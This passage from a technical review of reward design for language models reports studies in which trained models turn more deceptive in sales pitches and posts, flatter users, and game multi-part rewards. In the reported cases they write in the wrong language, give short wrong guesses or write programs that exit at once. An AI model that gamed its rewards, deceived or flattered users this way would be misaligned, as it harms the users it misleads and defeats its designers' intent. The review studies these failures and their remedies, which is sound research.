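| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, most clearly in Qwen's social media posts, where it nearly tripled. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave a death toll of 80 when the article had reported at least 78. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate even as they became more popular. The small rise in Llama's sales pitches may be noise, since three runs of the detector on the original model's pitches gave results from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent.

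El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the simpler training method and the rise from text feedback. The 14.0 per cent is relative to a low starting rate, and the "sales" are choices between two pitches. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by facts such as age and income instead of by biography, misleading sales pitches still increased on average, but false claims in election messages did not.

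The gain in popularity carried over to people in the one case El and Zou checked. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. They saw only the pitches, so the comparisons did not measure how they would have felt about a product that did not match its description.

### What approval leaves out

Users are sometimes harmed by the replies they approve of. In the therapy setting, the manipulable user enjoys the reply and suffers later, while the developer gets a better rating. Other people may be harmed too. Williams and colleagues' assistant praised a pharmacist's plan to take medicine from her workplace and sell it to pay for gambling, and her employer could not rate the reply. In El and Zou's markets, a seller with a misleading pitch gains at the expense of the buyer and of more honest competitors. False election messages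 can affect people who never read them, because the winner governs them too.

An assistant that agrees with its users can also leave each of them worse informed without saying anything false. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that an assistant that agrees with every user may appear to represent many views, although no user hears an opposing one. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow the user's opinion on contested questions, and did poorly on a measure of whether they changed position for good reasons or under pressure. A reward for agreeing with each user separately never reveals that users disagree, unlike a reward that has to balance raters with conflicting views.

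Paid raters avoid part of the problem. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share and cannot target the one person in fifty who will reward bad advice. But paid raters do not know whether the advice worked for the person who asked, which is the best argument for using ratings from users. OpenAI defends user ratings on similar grounds, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. Users' reactions after release were also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it discovered the problem with GPT-4o.

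Critics disagree about whether that information belongs in a reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose response appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Williams and colleagues also advise against optimising for user feedback. Their experiments support that advice most strongly where users cannot see what happened or will feel the consequences only later. A user who has just run a piece of code or cooked from a recipe can judge the answer much better. The traveller with the failed booking could give an informed rating only after arriving at the airport.

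## Language models trained on several rewards at once

Researchers who train smaller models report every reward component separately, which OpenAI did not do in its account of the GPT-4o update. Their experiments show how one component can dominate a combined reward. The components are criteria for a single answer, such as whether it is correct, follows the required format and is short enough. Some of the repairs would not suit a reward whose components represent different people.

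### Scoring answers against each other

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 as a cheaper way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model first writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight. The designers' scoring rules then give each answer a reward. Finally, training makes the answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on each answer's advantage:

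advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers to a question earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these advantages the same whether success earns 1, 100 or 0.001. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

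When a reward has several components, designers usually add them up and calculate the advantage from the total. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation in this calculation.

### The component that varies most

Adding the components first gives the most influence to whichever one varies most within the group, as Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues show in *MO-GRPO* (2025). If the components are independent, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. For example, if two components have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5, their sum has a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.5²), or about 0.502. The first component then has a correlation of about 0.10 with the advantage, and the second about 0.995. Training would optimize the second almost exclusively, even if the designers thought the two equally important.

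This can happen when both scores run from 0 to 1. The model's answers may all get similar marks on one and very different marks on the other.

The remedy, MO-GRPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward component and then adds the advantages. If two components are independent, each then has a correlation of about 0.71 with the total. Changing a component's units does not affect the total, which is also true of the product rule but not of a plain sum.

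Ichihara and colleagues tested this by training small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One component of the reward scored accuracy and the other scored readability, and the readability scores varied more. As a held-out measure, they asked GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained model's translations with the original model's. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training method | Accuracy | Readability | Judge preferred it to the original |
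|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped using Japanese at all, "translating" an English sentence into simpler English. Ichihara and colleagues chose readability partly because it matters to readers such as children, but this translation would not help a Japanese child.

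The same thing happened with Chinese. The original Llama model produced text that was not Chinese 14.7 per cent of the time, which rose to 68.7 per cent after GRPO and fell to 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language cut GRPO's rate to 1.2 per cent, and the judge then preferred its translations to the original model's 71.5 per cent of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0. Much of the problem therefore came from a readability score that the model could raise by writing in the wrong language, and fixing that component worked almost as well as normalising the components. GRPO also did no harm in some of the other tests. When two other models translated into Japanese, the judge preferred the GRPO-trained version to the original at least slightly more than half the time.

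Fixing each component's scale in advance, using older translation data, also prevented the hacking. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that putting the components on a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group.

Giving rewards equal influence can also leave a model's scores almost unchanged. In another experiment, one reward came from a reward model that tended to favour long answers, and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. After training with MO-GRPO, Qwen's reward-model score was 5.51, compared with 5.55 before, and its length score was 0.44, compared with 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result when two important objectives conflict, though a designer might want more improvement from training.

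### Differences that disappear in the total

*GDPO* (2026) points out that adding the components before normalising can also erase the difference between partial and complete success. Suppose an answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format. In one group, half the answers earn nothing and half earn only the format point, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, half earn nothing and half earn both points, so the totals are 0 and 2. After normalisation, the advantages are −1 and +1 in both groups, so training reinforces a correct, well-formatted answer no more strongly than a wrong answer in the right format.

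GDPO normalises each component within the group before adding the components together. In the group with only format points, every answer has the same correctness score, so that component contributes nothing and the advantages are still −1 and +1. In the other group, both components contribute, and the advantages are −2 and +2. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions, which keeps the second pair twice as large as the first. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this rescaling is meant to stop the adjustments from growing as designers add components.

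### The component that is easiest to earn

A component can also dominate the combined reward because it is easy to satisfy. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on maths problems with three equally weighted components: accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from these totals shows that format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2.

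Most answers were now short, correctly formatted and wrong. Such an answer scores 2, while a correct answer that is long and badly formatted scores 1. A perfect answer would score 3, but training can reinforce perfect answers only if the model produces some. Once short wrong answers fill most groups, few correct ones remain to learn from, so the model has trouble recovering.

When Qwen3-4B was trained with equal weights, its average accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent, while the average of its three component scores rose from 46.0 to 75.4.

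Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) use a simple model in *Multi-Reward Hacking* to explain why this happens even when every component measures something the designers want. In it, a language model can either guess briefly or work carefully. A careful attempt is both correct and brief 10 per cent of the time, because some problems have short solutions. The other 90 per cent of careful attempts are long, and nine in ten of those are correct. A careful attempt therefore has a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 chance of being correct and a 0.1 chance of being brief. A guess is always brief and is correct 10 per cent of the time.

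| | Brief guess | Careful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Chance of being brief | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| True reward, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.829 |

When the two scores are added, a guess earns 0.09 more on average than a careful attempt. If the criteria conflict, a careful attempt earns one point for correctness when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, while a guess always earns one point for brevity. The difference is therefore the chance of a conflict (0.9) multiplied by the chance that a careful attempt then fails (0.1). A guess would still score higher on average if careful attempts failed only one time in a thousand.

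Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up guessing every time, whatever mixture of behaviour it starts from. The proof tracks GRPO's average updates, ignoring sampling noise, and covers any reward rule that treats the two components alike and gives a higher reward for satisfying one than for satisfying neither. A guess gets, on average, at least as large an advantage as a careful attempt, whatever the other answers in the group, and training compounds the difference.

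The process can be slow and look harmless at first. In one calculation, 45 per cent of the model's answers were initially careful attempts, 5 per cent were guesses and 50 per cent satisfied neither criterion. Training first replaced this last group mainly with careful attempts, so the true reward rose. It then replaced the careful attempts with guesses, which made up 99 per cent of answers after about 10,000 adjustments.

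Taking the minimum or the product of the average scores for correctness and brevity does not solve this either. The model scores highest under either rule by mixing the two behaviours, guessing about half the time. Both rules treat the components alike, although correctness matters more here.

### What happened in real training

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard maths problems, with correctness as the primary component of the reward. In one setting, the secondary component rewarded answers of fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). In another, it imitated a faulty grader by rewarding negative final answers, although only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives pass@4, the share of test problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

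| Training reward | Brief, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |

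When a reward for brevity was added at equal weight, both models learned to reply with only a guess, about nine tokens long. With the faulty grader, they gave negative answers almost every time.

With the brevity reward, the larger model's accuracy ended above its starting level, so the result is not a collapse in the strict sense. The untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens and the limit was 512, so it probably ran out of room on many problems. The trained model still missed most of the improvement that training on correctness alone would have brought. In the negative-answer setting, both models ended well below their starting accuracy. The same was true of a programming task in which the secondary component rewarded programs that finished within three milliseconds, which no correct program did. The larger model learned to write programs that exit at once, and its pass@4 fell from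 0.459 to 0.108.

A much larger model, with 30 billion parameters, took longer to fail. In the negative-answer setting, its accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only version for most of training, so a test halfway through would have found nothing wrong. Its accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for the correctness-only version.

Practitioners have also run into this problem. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training a search agent on a reward with five components. The model hacked the version that added the components together, and Verma replaced it with one that depended on correctness. The book also describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, training on answer accuracy alone collapsed but training on several rewards did not, so using a single component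 does not guarantee safety.

### Are the weights simply wrong?

One could object that these designers chose bad weights. If correctness matters nine times as much as brevity, they should have weighted it that way in the reward. In the two-behaviour model, this objection is correct about the averages, because the careful attempt scores higher whenever brevity has less than 0.9 times the weight of correctness. And if the designers did value the two equally, the guess would be the better answer and would not count as hacking.

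However, changing the weights does not always change training under GRPO. Suppose a question is so hard that none of the eight answers is correct, and two of them are brief. The brief answers receive a reward equal to the brevity weight, and the others receive zero. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the brief answers get an advantage of 1.73, whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001. Reducing the weight on brevity therefore has no effect on questions that the model cannot yet answer.

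Li and colleagues calculated how small the weight on the other criterion must be when no answer can satisfy both that criterion and correctness. If careful attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time, any weight smaller than the weight on correctness is safe. If they succeed 30 per cent of the time and the model starts out mostly guessing, even a thousandth of the weight on correctness is too much. Real training sets contain both easy and hard questions, so a single weight may suit some questions and not others.

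The experiments support this. In the negative-answer setting, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.616 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, nearly as well as with correctness alone. The smaller model scored only 0.040 with the same weights. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the secondary component on the smaller model, and all of them eventually led to nearly 100 per cent negative answers, though lower weights took longer to do so.

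Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest that the weights are only part of the explanation. With the same equal weights, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 37.5 per cent after GRPO, 52.5 after GDPO and 54.3 after PPO. PPO is an older algorithm that compares answers with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. All three results were below the untrained model's 55.9 per cent, but they varied by almost 17 points depending on the algorithm.

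The objection is partly right. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the weights work as designers expect in the two-behaviour model, and the careful attempt wins whenever the relative weight on brevity is below the success rate. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on real models only with equal weights, which failed. They did not test whether a small weight would be reliable without the division, and they tried no weight below 0.1. A designer would still need to know how often careful attempts succeed, which changes as the model learns.

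### When normalising each component helps

Results are mixed on whether normalising each reward component separately helps. Doing so prevented hacking in Ichihara and colleagues' translation tests, and GDPO, which uses this approach, preserved much more accuracy than GRPO in Yuan and colleagues' maths tests. But MO-GRPO, which also uses it, did no better than a plain sum of the rewards in most of Li and colleagues' experiments, and Verma's book calls GDPO a "per-channel idea that failed".

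The rarity of each kind of success within a group may partly explain this. The table shows the advantages for three groups of eight answers when correctness and brevity each earn one point and no answer is both correct and brief.

| Answers in the group | Method | Long, correct | Brief, wrong | Long, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None correct, 4 brief, 4 neither | GRPO | – | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| | MO-GRPO | – | 1.00 | −1.00 |
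| 1 correct, 4 brief, 3 neither | GRPO | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| | MO-GRPO | 1.65 | 0.62 | −1.38 |
| 6 correct, 1 brief, 1 neither | GRPO | 0.38 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.20 | 0.91 | −2.11 |

MO-GRPO favours whichever success is rare in the group, which may be brevity rather than correctness. If only one answer is correct, MO-GRPO reinforces it much more strongly than the brief ones, as the designers want. If most answers are correct, it reinforces the single brief, wrong answer more than four times as strongly as the correct ones. If none is correct, normalising cannot help, because there is no correct answer to reinforce.

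How often one answer can satisfy both criteria also matters. In Li and colleagues' two-behaviour model, MO-GRPO switched to guessing sooner than GRPO when 10 per cent of careful attempts were both correct and brief. When they raised this share to 20 per cent and started from the same mixture of behaviour, MO-GRPO kept to careful attempts, while GRPO still switched to guessing. A translation can easily be both accurate and readable, which may be why normalising worked so well there. This would not explain every difference between the studies. Yuan and colleagues and Verma used GDPO on different tasks (maths problems and search), and nobody has yet compared the methods on both.

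### Setting limits on each component

Designers can also choose one objective to maximise and require the others to reach set levels. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as constrained RLHF. The usual method gives each requirement a weight that rises while the objective is below its required level and falls, eventually to zero, once the objective is above it.

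Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints for a slightly different purpose in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that their method first looks for the point at which raising a reward further stops improving a more trustworthy evaluation, then trains the model to reach that level while staying close to the base policy. As with the stopping point in the twelve-unit example, finding this level requires a measure that training does not use.

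Li and colleagues tested a constraint adapted from this work, and it failed in the maths experiments. With brevity as the secondary component, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.222, almost the same as with a plain sum. But the constraint required at least half the answers to be brief, with no upper limit. In the two-behaviour model, even the best policy that meets this requirement must guess 44 per cent of the time and is only 55 per cent accurate. Requiring 85 per cent accuracy and then maximising brevity would limit guessing to at most 7 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against constraints that protect the primary component.

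Recovery can be hard even after a gamed reward is removed. In one case, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps once more than half the answers were brief. The model trained on correctness alone from then on, but by the end it still gave only brief answers.

Li and colleagues added the usual KL penalty to the equal-weight sum to keep the model close to the base policy, but this did not solve the problem either. A weak penalty did not prevent the takeover, and one a hundred times stronger prevented nearly all learning.

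### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues' method, adaptive multi-reward projection, recalculates the weight of each reward component during training. A component gets more weight if its score is below the average of all the components, if it fluctuates a lot, or if it has stopped improving. The method turns each of these factors into a number, multiplies the three numbers, and rescales the results so that the weights average 1.

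If format and length both scored about 0.94 at step 40 of the diagnostic run while accuracy scored 0.09, the method would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the others about 0.2 each, considering only how far each score was from the average. A short, well-formatted wrong answer would then earn 0.4 instead of 2, and a correct answer that met neither of the other criteria would earn 2.6.

The table shows how this worked for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the three sets of competition problems. All the trained versions used GRPO.

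| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed, accuracy doubled | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Adaptive weights gave the best accuracy, though only about five points above the untrained model, and scored about 24 points lower on format and 25 lower on length than equal weights. On the AIME competition problems, which were the hardest, the format score was only 42.7. Yuan and colleagues explain that these problems need longer reasoning, so the model often reached the length limit before finishing its answer in the required format. This trade is sensible for someone who wants correct answers, but a poor one if another program rejects answers in the wrong format.

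Doubling the fixed weight on accuracy was not enough, because a correct answer with the wrong format and length earned 1.5 points, the same as a wrong answer with the right format and length.

The adaptive method does not account for which component matters most. It favoured accuracy because accuracy was lagging, and would have favoured format if format had been harder for the model to learn. Yuan and colleagues also tried giving accuracy a permanent advantage within the adaptive method, but this made little difference to average accuracy, which was 60.2 with the advantage and 60.7 without it.

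The benefit of adaptive weights depends on how much the reward components conflict. When Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions with citations, adaptive weights raised the average of correctness and citation quality from 59.2 to 75.6. The gain was less than one point when they trained models for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. In that experiment, the same reward model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the gain was not checked independently.

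### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues' own remedy, trust-anchored gating, gives no reward for the secondary component unless the answer also satisfies the primary one. In their main experiments, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a brief correct answer scores 1. In the two-behaviour model, a guess now scores 0.10 on average and a careful attempt 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then trains the model to work carefully from any starting point, as long as careful attempts sometimes succeed.

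When brevity was the secondary component, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with gating reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the plain sum and 0.634 for training on correctness alone. Its answers were 44 per cent shorter than those of the correctness-only model, so gating achieved much of the brevity the designers wanted while lowering pass@4 by about five points. In the negative-answer setting, where the secondary component was worthless, gating did about as well as correctness alone at both model sizes.

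Gating had a smaller advantage on Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to another family of models. With a brevity reward, gating gave an accuracy of 0.627, while the constraint that had failed on Qwen kept accuracy above 0.6. Training on correctness alone gave 0.766, so every method that shortened the answers lowered this model's accuracy considerably.

Gating also casts doubt on the claim that the combination rule alone is to blame. The gated reward equals an equally weighted sum of one component for a correct answer and another for an answer that is both correct and brief. On this view, the original mistake was to reward brevity in wrong answers, where it was of little use to anyone. Whether the fault lies in the combination rule or in how the component was defined, a criterion that has value only alongside another should earn no reward when the other is not met.

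The designers must know which component is primary, and Li and colleagues offer a test for cases where this is unclear. They train the model briefly on each component alone and choose as primary the one that changes its behaviour least, because they expect a component with an easy exploit to push the model towards strange new behaviour. The test picked correctness every time. In one case, training on brevity moved the smaller model twelve times as far from its original behaviour as training on correctness did. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a component can change the model very little and still be a poor measure of what the designers want.

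The gating method also assumes a single primary component. This is often reasonable when the components are criteria for an answer, but seldom when they are different people's interests. A brief wrong answer to a maths problem is worth very little, but water for the farmers below a dam is valuable to them even if the lake has flooded its shore. If the shore residents' interests were the primary component, a gated reward would give the agent no credit for that water.

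## One reward model for people who disagree

In RLHF, designers often have no separate reward components to weigh, because one reward model learns from all the raters together. When raters disagree, training resolves the disagreement by a rule the designers may never have considered.

### From comparisons to a score

A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into a predicted choice:

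chance of preferring the first answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(first score − second score))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If one answer leads by one point, it should get 73 per cent of choices, and if it leads by three points, 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for who the rater is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

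Suppose 90 of every 100 raters always prefer a brief answer and the other 10 always prefer a detailed one. The brief answer wins 90 per cent of comparisons, so the best-fitting reward model scores it ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher. The model would learn the same scores if all 100 raters preferred the brief answer but each chose the detailed one by mistake a tenth of the time.

Training a policy on these scores can widen the brief answer's lead. By the formula that Shapira and colleagues applied to sycophancy, training multiplies the odds of the brief answer by *e*^(β × 2.2), or 9^β, where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the base policy gave the two answers equally often, the brief answer becomes 90 per cent likely when β is 1, which matches the raters, 98.8 per cent likely when β is 2, and 99.998 per cent likely when β is 5. When β is 10, even a 55 per cent majority of raters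 makes their preferred answer 88 per cent likely.

Many developers also replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, according to Halpern and colleagues. In this example, the brief answer would then win every comparison, and the other 10 raters' choices would not appear in the data.

### A Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from majority rule. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to much older work on paired comparisons.

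At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so answers that win more often on average get higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen score for every answer.

Take three answers. Sixty per cent of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
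|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters think A is the best of the three, but B gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have won, so including C changes the result even though nobody likes C best.

The scores therefore depend on which answers are compared, and language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Adding three near-copies of C would raise B's score to 88 per cent and leave A's at 60. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though the designers then have to decide what counts as close.

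The Borda count also does not account for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, the US government's need-based student grants. Suppose 80 per cent of students value a general answer about paying for college at 4 and an answer about the grants at 3, while the other 20 per cent value the general answer at 1 and the grants answer at 10. The grants answer has the higher average utility, 4.4 against 3.4. But the general answer wins 80 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward, because the comparisons don't record that students in the minority would each gain nine points from the grants answer while those in the majority would each lose one.

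Real reward models are further from the ideal, because the same parameters determine the scores of all answers. A change that improves the model's fit to one comparison may worsen its fit to another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

### What happens to the smaller group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a pooled reward model predicts the choices of each of two groups with conflicting preferences. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the raters and varied the ratio between the groups.

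| Ratio of group sizes | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of two to one, the model was already no better than chance for the smaller group. The overall accuracy that Chakraborty and colleagues report falls from 68.6 to 56.8 per cent between the first row and the last, but only because it counts the two groups equally. A developer who tested the model on raters in the same ten-to-one ratio as the training data would measure an overall accuracy of 68.9 per cent and miss the problem.

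MaxMin-RLHF instead starts with two reward models. It assigns each rater to whichever model better predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats. By the fourth round, it had sorted all 60 training raters correctly. It then trains the policy under the worst-off rule, with each step improving the policy for the group whose average reward is currently lowest.

The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's for three pairs of groups. Group A is the larger group when the sizes differ.

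| Pair | Group | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 | Worst-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 56.0% | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| 1 | B | 52.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| 2 | A | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| 2 | B | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | A | 55.9% | 56.0% | 57.8% |
| 3 | B | 52.6% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

With ten-to-one pooling, group A gained, but group B would have been better off with the untrained model. Under the worst-off rule, group A did at most about one percentage point worse than with its best pooled model at any ratio. The test used only 50 prompts, so a difference that small may be due to chance.

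This is encouraging, but MaxMin-RLHF appears to have trained on equal numbers from each group, so the fair comparison is with 1:1 pooling, over which group B gains less. A later paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), reports that MaxMin-RLHF serves the minority worse as the minority's share of the raters shrinks, and that the minority needs to be about 20 per cent of the raters to come close to parity. The 10 raters in the first example would be too few for that.

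A pooled reward model can also serve groups of equal size unequally. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters, which preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. The pooled model agreed with these groups' choices 41.2, 56.2 and 40.3 per cent of the time. Training separate reward models for three automatically detected clusters of raters raised these figures to 68.8, 63.5 and 73.1 per cent.

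Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the gap to a majority dominating two minorities, which cannot be right if all three groups had 20 members. The pooled model's overall accuracy of 46.9 per cent is also suspiciously low. A model that followed most raters on each pair would be right at least half the time, so this one had not learned the majority's view. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier learning problems rather than fairer treatment. The researchers trained no policy, so the study does not show what answers each group would have received.

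### When protecting the worst-off fails to help them

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared several rules for combining groups' rewards. In federated training, each group keeps its data and sends only its rewards to a central server. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. In one task, a small language model ranked four answers to a survey question by predicted popularity, and each country's reward depended on how many answers the model placed correctly for that country.

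| Rule for combining rewards | Average score | Worst-off country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Taking the minimum did worst on both the average and the result for the worst-off group, which it was supposed to protect. The adaptive rule, which gives more weight to countries that have scored badly so far, had the best average. Srewa and colleagues also credit it with the best result for the worst-off group, but plain averaging did slightly better on that measure.

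One possible reason is that they took the minimum separately for each question. Suppose one policy gives one country scores of 1 and 0.2 on two questions and gives another country 0.2 and 1. Each country averages 0.6. A second policy gives both countries 0.4 on both questions. The lowest score on each question is 0.2 under the first policy and 0.4 under the second, so the rule ranks the second higher, even though it leaves both countries worse off. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this by comparing the groups' averages over many prompts. On another task, predicting the share of people who chose each answer, the rules often gave almost identical results.

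### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Chakraborty and colleagues ask how pooling affects the smaller group. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether it serves people well even on average. They measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility they could have had.

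They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry formula, which multiplies the difference in utility by a number η. When one answer is worth 1 and the other 0, a person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if η is 1 and 98 per cent if η is 4.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly η/2 when η is large. The exact limit is about 1.08 for an η of 1, 2.07 for an η of 4, and 5 for an η of 10. The limit rises with η because more reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people prefer one answer. When people sometimes choose the answer that is worse for them, they do so mainly when they care little about the difference, so how often they choose each answer reveals something about the strength of their preference. That information is lost if they always pick their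 favourite.

Asking each person more questions may not be enough. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs pairs of populations that have opposite rankings by average utility but give identical data when each user repeats a comparison a fixed number of times. Halpern and colleagues describe more hopeful results, in which two comparisons per person identify the population's mix of preferences, but these depend on extra assumptions about how preferences are structured.

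Pooled RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, its worst-case distortion is at least about η and at most of the order of η². Gölz and colleagues found that, with the penalty, this distortion can grow exponentially in η. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It uses no reward model and looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons.

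Oko, Ulichney and colleagues judge RLHF much more favourably in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, although Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the base policy produces. In the three-answer example, if A and B are equally common, B gets the higher reward only when C makes up more than a fifth of the answers in the comparisons. A developer who made C a third of those answers would therefore train the policy towards B, even if the base policy almost never wrote C.

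The analysis limits how extreme the learned rewards can be. Under that limit, distortion in a typical case grows roughly as η times *B*. Here *B* is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the base policy produces it. A tenfold difference in frequency gives a log ratio of 2.3, and a thousandfold difference gives only 6.9. When the frequencies match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion.

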